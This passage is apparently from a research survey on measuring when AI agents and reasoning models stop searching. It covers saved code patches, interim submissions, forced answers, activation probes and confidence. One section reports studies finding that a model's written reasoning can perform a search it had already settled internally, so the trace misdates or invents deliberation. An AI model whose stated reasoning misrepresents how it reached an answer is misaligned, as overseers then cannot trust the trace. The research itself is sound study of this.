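The sums from the student experiment would be easy to reuse, but a language model may not have to do them one at a time, as the students did. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can in theory add a list of numbers in parallel. The models tested in the paper could do only a few such additions without written reasoning, but it warns that this limit may not last.

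Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured what models can do without writing out their reasoning. They estimated that GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes, and that the length of question models can answer at this rate has doubled roughly every year. By comparison, the students had two minutes for a whole round.

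A model might therefore evaluate many of the sums before making its first selection, and the record would contain no switches. An agent that can run code could calculate all 40 with one command. In either case, looking at one more option would take almost no extra effort.

### A menu of 20 configurations

A better menu hides each value until the agent requests it. Suppose an agent has to choose one of 20 server configurations named with random codes. Each has a performance score that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and this is in the prompt. The agent starts with a default selected, which has a score of 0.

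One tool measures a configuration and returns its exact score, another changes the selection, and a third submits it. The agent's payoff is the score of the configuration it submits minus 2 points for each measurement. The harness allows one measurement at a time and enough steps to measure all 20 configurations. It also keeps earlier results in view, because Li and colleagues found 23 episodes in which an agent had found the best product but rejected it after misreading, forgetting or misjudging a fact.

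Suppose the agent measures 34, 61, 47 and 83, always selects the best one so far, and submits the 83. Any stopping threshold must then be above 61 and no higher than 83. With a second menu, it measures 72, 15 and 79 and submits the 79, which narrows the range to above 72 and no higher than 79. If it then continues past an 85 with a third menu, no single threshold fits all three runs.

The log also shows which configurations the agent measured and rejected. The students' selections could not show which options they had rejected, so Caplin and colleagues suggested recording what people had looked at. Stopping at the best of the 20 is also no longer ambiguous, provided that some configurations remain unmeasured.

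With these values, the formula for the best reservation level becomes c = (100 − r)²/200. The best level is 80 when a measurement costs 2 points and 90 when it costs half a point. A researcher can run the task at both costs and see whether the agent's level changes. If it stays at 80, the agent is probably following a rule of thumb. If it rises to 90, the agent is adjusting its level to the cost, perhaps because it worked out the formula.

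An agent with a level of 80 would make about five measurements per menu and hold only two or three configurations, not counting the default. Estimating its level would therefore take many menus, but each one is much quicker to run than an eight-hour engineering task. A level found this way might not carry over to engineering, where an agent has to create its options and often misjudges their value.

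## Recording code revisions and interim submissions

A harness can log every selection an agent makes from a menu, but an agent writing a program usually selects nothing until it submits. It keeps editing the same files, and each edit overwrites the previous version, so a researcher has to copy the versions during the run or rebuild them afterwards.

### Saving the work after every step

Cim and colleagues saved copies of the work of agents repairing software in SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real problems reported on GitHub. The agent gets the code and a description of the problem, and hidden tests check whether its repair works.

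Their method uses a pause that occurs in every step. After each action, the agent sends the result to the language model and waits for a reply.

1. A logging proxy, a program placed between the agent and the model, intercepts the agent's request.
2. While the agent waits, the proxy compares the code with its state at the start of the task and saves the difference, known as a patch.
3. The proxy forwards the request to the model, and the run continues.
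4. After the run, the researchers test each saved patch in an isolated container, using the benchmark's official tests.
5. If several steps left the code unchanged, the researchers test that patch only once.

Even computing a patch could disturb the run. Git, which tracks versions of the code, keeps a list of changes prepared for the next commit, called the index. If the proxy added files to the index, the agent might notice them when it next checked the state of the code. Cim and colleagues therefore built each patch with a temporary index and left the agent's index unchanged. Withholding the test results from the agent was also important, because learning that it had passed would give it a new reason to stop.

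Automatic copies can affect the agent's behavior if the agent can use them. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which coding agents improve other agents. The system saves every file change as a commit and gives the coding agent a tool for viewing the history and restoring earlier versions. This helps the agent do its job, but an agent that can undo its changes may take more risks with a good version.

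A patch records only changes to tracked files, so it also omits the packages an agent installs, the databases it fills and the services it starts, as *Returning to Development States* (2026) points out. If a program needs a package that the agent installed at step 12, the saved code may fail in a fresh container even though it worked during the run. One solution is to save the whole machine. How much these omissions matter depends on what the agent submits. In *OWE-Bench*, for example, packages installed during the run do not carry over to the grader, so a researcher needs to save only the submitted files.

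Scoring the copies can take much more time and computing than saving them. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) scored coding agents' work at five-minute intervals. They left out two tasks with more than 14,000 tests each because they could not score all the copies reliably or in a practical amount of time. Overloading the scoring system can also produce false scores. In *Before They Can Solve* (2026), one candidate scored 0 when the system was overloaded and 0.347 on a clean rerun. In a test of sequential search, that 0 would have made it look as if the agent had switched to a much worse version.

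Some agents save their own versions as commits, but not all of these are attempts at the task. Among the commits it can match to the run, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) removes one only if the agent changed no task file, made an administrative change and described it as administrative. It keeps failed attempts, genuine reverts and unclear cases. This is a good rule for a threshold test too, because removing apparent steps backward would make the agent look more consistent than it was.

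### Rebuilding the versions from the trace

If nobody copied the files during a run, the trace may still contain enough information to recover their earlier versions. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents a description of a game, an interface to it and an empty file, and had them write a program that could play the game without calling a language model. The games included StarCraft II, Civilization and an unpublished roguelike dungeon game. Huang and Xiao then reconstructed the intermediate versions of the program from the traces. In principle, this means starting with the empty file and repeating the agent's edits in order.

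If the trace lacks one edit, every later version in the reconstruction can be wrong. Huang and Xiao therefore required two byte-for-byte matches. The last reconstructed version had to match the file the agent submitted, and any copy the agent had left in its workspace had to match the version reconstructed for the moment the copy was made. The second check can catch a mid-run error that the first would miss because the agent later rewrote the whole file. Every reconstruction they used passed both checks, apart from whitespace differences in one session.

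An exact copy of a program may still behave differently when a researcher reruns it. When Huang and Xiao replayed the final StarCraft II programs, the results matched the originals in 252 of 272 games. They attribute the 20 mismatches to differences between builds of the game engine. In the roguelike, the same program always gets the same result from the same starting conditions.

The method produced about 5,000 scored versions from roughly 140 sessions, or around 35 per session. It works on finished runs, as long as the trace contains every edit. A proxy has to be in place from the start, but it captures the files themselves, including changes made by scripts the agent ran.

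### Most software repairs contain few versions

Cim and colleagues ran five models on three versions of SWE-bench: Verified (500 Python tasks), Multilingual (300 tasks in nine programming languages), and Pro (harder tasks). The table gives their results for runs in which the agent produced a correct patch at some point.

| Model and benchmark | First edit already correct | Average number of distinct patches until correct | Correct patch broken, then repaired | Correct patch lost for good |
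|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 82% | 1.3 | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 80% | 1.7 | 8% | 4% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 70% | 1.9 | 11% | 5% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 66% | 1.7 | 10% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 48% | 2.8 | 31% | 8% |
| Seed-OSS, Pro | 38% | 3.6 | 17% | 4% |

The patch counts include the first correct patch, so the agents switched patches only about 0.3 to 2.6 times before they had a correct repair. The students who chose among sums switched 1.4 times on average after leaving the $0 option. Qwen3-Coder's typical successful run on Verified has a single patch, which passes. Like any run without a switch, it gives at most an upper bound on a reservation level.

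The harder tasks are more promising because agents needed several patches to solve them. A researcher could also rerun the tests on the saved patches and give partial credit, although the share of tests passed is a poor measure. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *CodeLift* that most tests in a typical repository already pass before the agent changes anything, and that a hundred easy tests may cover one small function. They group tests that give the same results across patches, then give more weight to groups that fewer kinds of patches pass. This produces a graded scale, but the agent cannot see the tests it is based on.

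Agents usually kept working after they had a correct patch. The termination lag is S − F, where F is the first step with a correct patch and S is the last step of the run. In successful runs by Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, the median share of steps that came after F was 35% to 60%, depending on the model and benchmark.

An agent that continued with a correct patch and later stopped with the same one is not necessarily evidence against a reservation level, because the agent may have been checking the patch rather than looking for a better one. Agents spent 48% to 63% of these extra steps on checks such as running tests, and another 15% to 29% on reading and searching the code. Only 2% to 6% of the steps changed the source code again, except for Seed-OSS, where the figure was 19%. A researcher who counted every step as a decision to continue searching would mistake this checking for search.

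In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent kept working, broke the patch and never recovered. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 914 repairs in which the agent edited the right functions but submitted a wrong patch. In 97 of them, the agent had made an edit close to the reference solution and later overwrote or corrupted it. Five of those 97 edits matched the reference solution exactly, and all five passed when Kim and colleagues submitted them.

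These agents moved from a better option to a worse one according to the hidden tests, which would violate sequential search. But they may have thought the later patch was better, or regarded the correct patch as unfinished and never considered submitting it. The saved files alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Current files, best-so-far and the version an agent would hand in

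Suppose an agent is making a program faster. Each number below is how many times faster a version runs than the original on the researcher's test cases.

| Step | What the agent has just done | Current files | Best-so-far | Would hand in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Finished a first version | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 9 | Rewritten half of the main loop | Does not run | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 13 | Finished the rewrite | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
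| 17 | Turned off caching to measure its effect | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 21 | Tried a shortcut it expects to fail on unusual inputs | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 26 | Removed the shortcut, restored caching and tuned the loop | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

The agent submitted after step 26. Its provisional choices fit a reservation rule, because it continued when the version it would have submitted was at 1.9 and stopped once that version was at 2.1. Any threshold above 1.9 and up to 2.1 fits the run.

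A researcher who used the value of the current files instead would wrongly reject this rule. The files got worse at steps 9, 17 and 26, and the agent kept working at 2.6 but stopped at 2.1. Using the best value so far would lead to the same mistake, since it was 2.6 both when the agent continued and when it stopped. The researcher can calculate both values from saved copies but has to infer what the agent would have handed in.

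The current files are a poor record of the agent's provisional choice because they may contain half-finished edits, as at step 9, or deliberate experiments, as at step 17. In one of Huang and Xiao's StarCraft II sessions, for example, the program went from 12 wins in 16 games to none, then ended with 13. They examined whatever was in the file when the session ended, so the agent had no reason to keep a good program there before then.

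Best-so-far removes these drops. Liu and colleagues, in *When Agents Slow Down*, use it to compare what agents achieve with different numbers of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. If submission i has score sᵢ and the agent has used bᵢ tokens by then, the best-so-far at a budget of b tokens is

S(b) = max {sᵢ : bᵢ ≤ b}.

For example, submissions scoring 40, 55, 48 and 62 give best-so-far scores of 40, 55, 55 and 62. The curve shows how good a solution the agent has found by a given point, but it can never fall. Liu and colleagues therefore leave out comparisons between two points in the same run when they measure how much an agent improves with more tokens.

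Best-so-far therefore cannot test sequential search, because even an agent that submitted random programs would pass.

The curve also tends to rise when an agent learns nothing from its earlier attempts. Suppose one run contains n independent attempts and another contains m, all equally likely to be good. Each of the n + m attempts has the same chance of being the best overall, so the run with n attempts contains the best one with probability n/(n + m). For example, a run of ten attempts beats a run of one with probability 10/11.

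A possible compromise is to keep only the versions that the agent tested itself. Xu and colleagues use these as checkpoints when they train coding agents, reasoning that an agent running its own tests may be checking whether its current edits could serve as a submission. This would remove most half-finished edits but probably not experiments, since the agent in the example would have tested its program after turning off caching at step 17 and after trying the shortcut at step 21. Agents also run tests that they expect to fail, such as to reproduce a bug before fixing it.

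### Interim submissions

A submission is stronger evidence of a provisional choice than a code revision, because the agent itself puts the version forward. In *OWE-Bench*, an agent can submit as often as it likes. The benchmark keeps a fixed copy of each submission and grades the last one, so each copy shows which version would be graded if the agent stopped there. An early draft that the agent submits in case it runs out of time still counts as a choice, because the agent prefers having that draft graded to the alternative it had at that moment.

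The record of submissions is incomplete, however, because an agent may finish a better version and wait an hour before submitting it, perhaps to run more tests. During that hour, its last submission is worse than what it would hand in if it had to stop and could submit once more.

Cole and colleagues went back and graded all the earlier submissions. In runs with at least two different submissions, the final one scored an average of 0.018 below the best, on a scale where 1 is the task's ceiling. Picking the submission with the highest development score from each run would have improved on the agents' own choices by only 0.006.

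The shortfall was largest in aircraft design, at 0.047, where some agents kept working after producing their best design. It was 0.008 for concrete buildings and below 0.004 for two tasks in which agents reconstructed machine parts from drawings or scans.

These results fit sequential search fairly well, but they compare only the last submission with the best one. A run with submissions worth 50, 20 and 60 would have no shortfall, even though the agent replaced a version worth 50 with one worth 20. To test sequential search, a researcher would have to compare each submission with the next, using the scores the agent could see.

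In other studies, an agent may submit a program to find out how good it is, without intending it as a final answer. Liu and colleagues gave their agents a script that returned a score and detailed feedback for each submission. The prompt told the agents to submit early and often, beginning with a simple brute-force solution. The researchers also resumed any agent that stopped before using its token budget, which was 100 million tokens in the main experiment. Their records are useful for studying how solutions improve, but they cannot show a reservation level because the agents could not choose when to stop.

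### Why an earlier version often only seems better

A researcher who scores every saved version will often find one that scored higher than the version the agent submitted. Some of these differences come from luck, so a higher score does not by itself show that the agent failed to recognize its best work.

Suppose an agent writes ten equally good versions with a true score of 60, and each measured score contains a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 3. The highest of the ten scores will be about 64.6 on average, while the final version's score will average 60. The agent seems to have lost 4.6 points, even though the final version is as good as the others. The gap appears because the researcher picked the version with the largest positive error and then used that same score to measure how good it was.

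Huang and Xiao measured this effect in the roguelike. They scored every version on the same 80 starting conditions. When they used those scores to pick the best version from each session, it beat the final version by a median of 0.05 on the exam's scoring scale. The median gain fell to 0.01 when they picked the version using half of the starting conditions and scored it on the other half.

The luck came from which 80 starting conditions were in the exam, because some versions happened to suit them better than others. Repeating the original exam would not have revealed the problem, since the roguelike gives a program the same result every time.

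The corrected figure understates what agents lost, because with only 40 starting conditions to choose by, the researchers would sometimes have missed the best version. They also found a gain of at least 0.02 in 36 of 100 sessions, so some agents probably did leave a better program behind. In one StarCraft II session, an early version won all 16 exam games and the final one won 12. Huang and Xiao treat this as a real exception, but 16 games are a small sample. A program that wins 85% of its games would win all 16 about 7% of the time.

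The same error affects the shortfall in *OWE-Bench*, because Cole and colleagues used the same hidden scores to find the best submission and to measure its advantage. On the concrete-building and part-reconstruction tasks, adjusting for grader noise reduced the shortfall to about 0.003.

They also ran a larger test on 576 runs of two tasks, designing concrete buildings and arranging a program's functions, and added copies of the work from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through each run. The version with the best hidden score beat the final one by 0.028, but about half of that was grading noise on the concrete task. Choosing by development score, as the agent could have done, changed the hidden score by −0.0008, which is indistinguishable from zero.

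This error can distort a threshold test by making a change between two equally good versions look like a switch to a worse one. It also inflates the estimated reservation level if a researcher uses the highest score in a run as the value at which the agent stopped, and the inflation grows with the number of versions. A researcher can reduce both problems by using one set of cases to choose which versions to compare and a new set to score them.

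## Eliciting candidate answers from reasoning and scratchpads

A researcher can copy a coding agent's files after every step, but until a model answers a question, it leaves only the text of its scratchpad, usually a reasoning trace and sometimes a notes file. To get the model's provisional answer, the researcher can cut the reasoning short and force an answer, look for answers the model has already written down, or train a probe. A probe is a small classifier that predicts the answer from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

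### Forcing an answer partway through

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a full procedure for forced answers and applies it mainly to the Qwen3 family of open-weight models.

1. Let the model finish its reasoning, then split the text into sentences R₁, …, Rₙ.
2. Take the question and only the first i sentences.
3. Add the token that marks the end of the model's reasoning.
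4. Add an answer prefix, which is the beginning of an answer in the required format, so that the model has to continue with the answer itself.
5. Record that answer as Aᵢ, and repeat for every i from 0 to n.

A₀ is the answer the model gives with no reasoning. The answer trajectory is the sequence (A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ), and the number of switches is the number of steps i from 0 to n − 1 at which Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁.

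The prefix depends on the task. For a multiple-choice question, it is a structured answer that lacks only the letter, and the researchers record the letter with the highest probability. When the model must choose a tool, the prefix is a tool call that lacks only the tool's name. Search queries are harder to compare because two can mean the same thing in different words. Datta and colleagues therefore turned each query into a vector that represents its meaning and counted two queries as equal if their cosine similarity was at least 0.9.

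The researcher elicits the forced answers from copies of a finished trace, so they cannot disturb the original run. This requires editing the model's reasoning and making the model continue from the edited text. Interfaces to closed models generally do not allow this, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models.

### Brief flips and the hold-for-k rule

Forced answers often change for a sentence or two and then change back. Datta and colleagues call this a transient flip if the model returns to its earlier answer within three steps. The Qwen3 models averaged about three transient flips per trace on multiple-choice and numeric questions. On these tasks the researchers always recorded the most probable answer, so random sampling can't explain the flips. The forced answer seems sensitive to exactly where the text stops.

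Taken literally, the sequence C; B; C violates sequential search. To remove such flips, Datta and colleagues accept a new answer only after it has held for k consecutive steps:

held answer at step i = Aᵢ if the last k forced answers are all Aᵢ; otherwise, the held answer from step i − 1.

Here is the rule with k = 3, starting with C as the held answer.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
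|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | C | C | B | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| Held answer | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | D | D |

The forced answers switch three times, and the held answers switch once. B disappears from the held answers because it lasted only one step. D first appears at step 5, but the rule doesn't accept it until step 7.

This delay could badly distort a threshold test. If the model had stopped reasoning at step 6, it would have answered D while the held answer was still C. A model with a reservation level should stop soon after it reaches a satisfactory answer, so the rule tends to delete the switch to that answer, which matters most for the test. A researcher can avoid this by using the model's actual answer as the last entry and dating each accepted switch from the step where the new answer first appeared.

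Smoothing also makes almost any trace look more like sequential search, so the researcher should fix k in advance and report the results with and without smoothing. A long hold doesn't prove that the model has settled on an answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested rules that ended a model's reasoning after one to eight identical forced answers in a row. Longer holds prevented some premature stops, but no setting was both safe and efficient.

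The table shows how much the number of switches varied by task for the model Qwen3-4B.

| Task | Traces with no switch | Switches per trace | Switches per trace after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric answer | 19.4% | 7.15 | 1.64 |
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 3.59 | 0.61 |
| Search query | 53.5% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Choice of tool | 97.7% | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Datta and colleagues report that, averaged over the tasks, this model changed its answer in only 32% of queries and wrote another 760 tokens on average after its last change. It changed its answer at least once in about 81% of numeric problems but in only 2% of tool choices, where it almost always kept the tool it would have named without any reasoning.

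The tool choices would provide little data for a threshold test, but harder questions are more promising. On three difficult benchmarks of mathematics, science and expert knowledge, the smoothed trajectories averaged between 1.3 and 2.1 switches, about as many as the students made.

### When the model has no answer yet

If the prefix leaves room only for a letter, the model will supply one even if it has not reached a conclusion. The probability of that letter can help identify these cases.

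Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence from three open-weight models working on mathematics, logic and science problems. They defined the model's confidence at step i, pᵢ, as the probability of its most likely answer. They then set a cutoff τ halfway between its confidence with no reasoning and its confidence with the full trace:

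τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀).

For example, if p₀ = 0.2 and pₙ = 0.9, the cutoff τ is 0.55. At or below τ, the model has no guess. Above τ, it has a final guess if its forced answer matches its answer after the full trace, and a mid-guess otherwise.

On a set of competition-style mathematics problems, almost all GPT-OSS-20B traces started without a guess. Many then went straight to the final answer, while others passed through one or more mid-guesses, which had an average probability of 0.69. Traces with mid-guesses were more than twice as long (688 tokens versus 306).

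The mid-guesses were probably real candidates, because the model tended to produce the same ones when it solved the same problem again from scratch. The median overlap between the sets of mid-guesses in two traces was 0.71, where 1 means the sets are identical.

A threshold test should treat a step without a guess as having no provisional choice, much like the time students spent with the $0 option selected. Otherwise, the record will contain switches between answers that the model never considered.

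Scalena and colleagues excluded problems that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and traces in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5, so their findings describe problems on which reasoning made a large difference. They also point out that the added prefix itself pushes the model to commit to an answer when it might have kept reasoning.

### When the forced answer is a fresh guess

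A model can also produce a forced answer by doing new work after its reasoning is cut off. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, stopped models after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of their reasoning on mathematics and programming problems. In one version, they only closed the reasoning and let the model answer freely. In the other, they also added the start of an answer in the required format.

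Accuracy generally rose the later Wu and colleagues cut the reasoning, which suggests that the forced answers reflected the models' progress. But after early cuts on hard problems, models that could answer freely often continued to reason in their answers, which were up to ten times as long as usual. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. Because the model has reasoned further, its final answer may not be the one it held at the cut.

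On mathematics problems, requiring the format immediately made the answers shorter but less accurate, as one would expect if some of the correct answers had come from work done after the cut. On programming problems, the format had little effect because the models kept reasoning in code comments. Researchers should therefore record the length of every forced answer and discard those that contain new reasoning.

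Wu and colleagues also changed the problem while the model was working on it, and accuracy fell by up to 60% when the change came late. Text inserted into a live run can affect everything that follows, which is another reason to force answers only on copies of the run.

A model can also produce a fresh guess without writing anything extra. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looked for the shortest opening part of a correct trace from which the model could give the correct answer. The median was a single step in six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark tested.

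The same openings were much less useful to another model. On competition mathematics, Qwen3-30B-Thinking could do without the last 91% of its steps on average. When the researchers gave its openings to GPT-4o mini, that model could do without only 31%. For DeepSeek-R1's openings, the figures were much closer, at 69% for DeepSeek-R1 itself and 58% for GPT-4o mini. Zhai and colleagues think that Qwen3 is unusually good at extracting answers from text in its own style. Qwen3 may also have solved the problems from the questions, with little help from the openings. GPT-4o mini may be worse at mathematics, so the gap does not measure guessing alone.

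Their method counts the first correct forced answer even if the next one is wrong, which makes early answers look more settled than they were. It also starts after one step of reasoning, so it cannot show how often the model would have been right with none. Recording A₀ fills this gap. If a forced answer matches A₀, the researcher has no evidence that the model found it by reasoning. Such matches are common in some tasks. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that on 67% of test questions, the immediate answer of a model trained to forecast events matched its most common answer after free reasoning.

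### Reading answers the model has already written

Forcing an answer is an intervention because it makes the model produce text it would not otherwise have written. Passive reading uses only the existing text, so it cannot make the model invent an answer, but that text may not contain one.

Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026), in *MamaReason*, compared the two approaches on a medical model adapted from Google's Gemma 4. The model had to diagnose 434 cases in maternal and child health, with up to 3,000 tokens for its first attempt. In 94 cases, it gave no usable answer, usually because it was still reasoning at the limit. The software then closed the reasoning and prompted the model for a diagnosis.

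The researchers also used rules to search the unfinished reasoning for a diagnosis the model had already chosen. The rules match phrases such as "let's go with", "I'll answer" and "the most likely diagnosis is", and extract the words that follow as a candidate. They skip candidates that come right before a question mark or begin with words like "this" or "that". If several candidates remain, the rules use the last one. If none remain, they record no answer.

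The rules found a diagnosis in 75 of the 94 cases, and in 67 of those it matched the one the model gave when asked to finish. On an earlier version of the model, they found a diagnosis in 75 of 93 cases, but only 58 matched. Some mismatches occurred because the model changed its diagnosis. In one case, it had written that it would go with juvenile idiopathic arthritis and then answered osteosarcoma. Others were extraction errors, including one where the rules extracted "something like" as a diagnosis.

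Counting how often each candidate appears would be simpler but would confuse discussing a candidate with choosing it. In 338 of the 340 cases that the model answered normally, it mentioned its diagnosis at least twice in the last 500 tokens of its reasoning, but it explicitly selected that diagnosis at least twice in only 15 cases.

Requiring two explicit selections of the same diagnosis works somewhat like the hold-for-k rule. When Adewuyi and colleagues took the first diagnosis that the model had selected twice, it matched the final answer in 84 of 91 cases. This rule gives an earlier reading but misses any change in the model's choice after the second selection.

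The same approach would work on an agent's notes file and on any visible reasoning from a closed model. The rules would have to suit the agent's phrasing, and the researcher should check a sample of the results by hand. A note that names the best version so far is good evidence of a provisional choice if the agent wasn't filling in a template that required it.

### Written reasoning can lag behind the answer

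A model may favor an answer well before its text shows it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured this lag in *Reasoning Theater* by predicting a model's final answer from the same partial reasoning trace in three ways. They forced the model to answer at that point, trained a probe on its activations, and had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text. Gemini had to name the answer the model seemed to be heading for or say that the text did not yet show one.

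The experiments tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, but the reader could do so only later.

To measure this, Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose over a trace. A difference near zero means the two improved together, while a large difference means the probe could predict the answer before the reader could infer it from the text.

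| Model | Recall questions | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to explain the term "New World Order". The probe gave the final answer a probability above 90% before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

This trace reads like a search through four options, although the model probably had its answer from the beginning. On easy questions, passive reading can therefore suggest a search that did not happen and date a choice much too late. On hard questions, at least for DeepSeek-R1, the text reflected the model's choices more accurately.

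Some expressions of doubt do seem informative. In 215 of 522 recall traces by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90% or more throughout. Steps in which the model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realization were about half as common in these traces as in the others. But the researchers found no consistent relationship between when such steps occurred and when the probe's prediction changed, so a sentence such as "wait, let me reconsider" is a poor marker for the moment of a switch.

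### What a probe can add

A probe needs only the activations that the model computes anyway, so it can predict the answer at every token without adding any text. Boppana and colleagues used a probe that combines activations from all the text so far. On the recall questions, it predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer correctly 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the text. A simpler probe that used one token's activations at a time was correct 32% of the time, barely better than chance.

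The researchers also tested whether the probe was solving the questions itself by training an identical probe on randomly assigned answers. Its accuracy was 28%, about chance, which suggests that the original probe was reading information the model had already computed.

The main problem for a threshold test is that Boppana and colleagues trained the probe to predict the model's final answer rather than its provisional ones. Suppose a model favors B for 30 steps, finds a mistake and ends with D. An ideal predictor of the final answer would predict D as early as it could, so the record would not show the switch.

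The probe did sometimes track changes in the model's answer. On a question about Python, it assigned about 90% probability to an answer that was correct for an older version, then changed its prediction when the model's reasoning identified the version difference. Training the probe on the forced answer from the same step is safer, although the probe would then learn any errors in the forced answers.

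Scalena and colleagues similarly trained probes to recognize whether a model had no guess, an intermediate guess or a final guess, using labels from forced answers. On problems like those used for training, the probes detected when the model settled on its final answer, with a delay of at most two steps, in 92% of traces for GPT-OSS-20B but only 62% for a Gemma 4 model. A researcher would have to test a probe separately on each model before using it to identify when that model switches answers.

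Probes can also reveal bad forced answers. In two mid-sized models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, while the probe's predictions continued to improve. Boppana and colleagues suggest that cutting off the reasoning led these models to make up a plausible answer from the calculation in progress. When the two methods disagree like this, the researcher should not treat the forced answer as the model's choice.

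### Confidence as the value of an answer

These methods all recover an answer, but to test for a threshold, the researcher also needs to know the answer's value. As with pass/fail repairs, answers that can only be right or wrong cannot show a level at which the agent stops, so the researcher has to look for a threshold in the model's confidence, which can take any value from 0 to 1. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected value of 0.8.

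*STEP* (2026) describes a simple way to measure confidence at each step. The researcher cuts the reasoning off at that step, adds "Final Answer:", and reads the probability that each candidate answer is the next token. Dividing each probability by the total for all candidates makes them add up to 1.

Suppose the probabilities for A, B, C and D are 0.02, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.08. They add up to 0.80, so the model's confidence in B is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. The remaining 0.20 is on tokens that are not answers. This remainder is worth recording before the division removes it, because a large one suggests that the model was not ready to answer.

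Asking the model how sure it is may not work, because stated confidence can't explain when reasoning stops if it doesn't change during reasoning. The forecasting model in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* stated about the same confidence whether or not it had reasoned about the question.

Using confidence changes what a reservation level means. In Caplin and Dean's theory, each option has a fixed value. A model's confidence in an answer can rise from 0.4 to 0.9 as it checks that answer, so a search can make progress without the model switching answers. A model that goes from C to B and back to C may also be responding sensibly to new considerations, so the no-cycle condition no longer tests its consistency.

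Stopping at "good enough" then means stopping once the model is confident enough in its answer. A model with a confidence threshold of 0.9 accepts up to a 10% chance of error by its own estimate. Unlike the car buyer, it does not settle for an answer it rates as worse than another it could have had.

*Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) measured the model's confidence across 480 traces on competition mathematics, each time just before it wrote "Wait". Further reasoning improved the answers most when confidence was low and hardly at all when it was high. If each further step takes time or compute, there should be a level of confidence above which continuing is no longer worthwhile.

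Training may not penalize a model for reasoning longer. Zhai and colleagues describe reasoning as a series of attempts, each of which succeeds with probability p, and a correct answer requires K successes. They argue that if training rewards only correct answers, no policy that stops after a finite average time is optimal. The argument works only if the model can't tell whether an attempt has succeeded. Otherwise, it could stop at the Kth success, after K/p attempts on average, and always be right. A model that remains unsure has no reason to stop at any confidence level short of certainty, so a researcher looking for a stopping threshold should penalize token use.

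The existing traces do not fit a simple confidence threshold very well. Scalena and colleagues found that the Gemma 4 model often settled on its final answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Both then kept reasoning, although their confidence stayed high. In the 215 traces where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, a threshold of 90% or lower would have ended the reasoning immediately, if the probe's confidence matched the model's own.

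The later text may have been checking, and it had a small effect on the answer. When Scalena and colleagues changed 20% of the numbers in the text after the point where GPT-OSS-20B had settled, the model still gave the same answer 95% of the time. When they changed half of the numbers, this fell to 72%. When they instead kept only the text up to that point and changed half of its numbers, the model gave the same answer just 27% of the time.

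A higher threshold, say 0.98, could still fit these traces, but it would be hard to distinguish from a steady rise in confidence. In *SanSi* (2026), a model that processes a question in loops became more confident with every loop, even after its answer had settled and when the answer was wrong. If confidence only rises, some threshold will fit any stopping rule, as in the bike-rental run.

Confidence also tends to jump, which makes it harder to locate a stopping threshold precisely. In more than 3,000 traces by GPT-OSS-20B, the largest one-step rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times as large as the second largest. If a model's confidence goes from 0.2 to 0.95 in one sentence and the model then stops, any threshold above 0.2 and up to 0.95 could explain the stop. On such problems, confidence is only slightly more informative than a pass/fail grade. Researchers need questions on which confidence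 rises in several smaller steps.

The confidence scale also needs checking against accuracy, which a researcher can do by grouping the forced answers by confidence and measuring how often each group is right. In *SanSi*, wrong answers that never changed had a mean confidence of 0.782, slightly higher than the 0.763 for right answers that the model reached after changing its answer. Boppana and colleagues found that their probe's confidence was well calibrated for DeepSeek-R1 but too high for GPT-OSS-120B on the science questions. If a model is overconfident, stopping at a given confidence level lets through more errors than that level suggests, as with the coding contracts.

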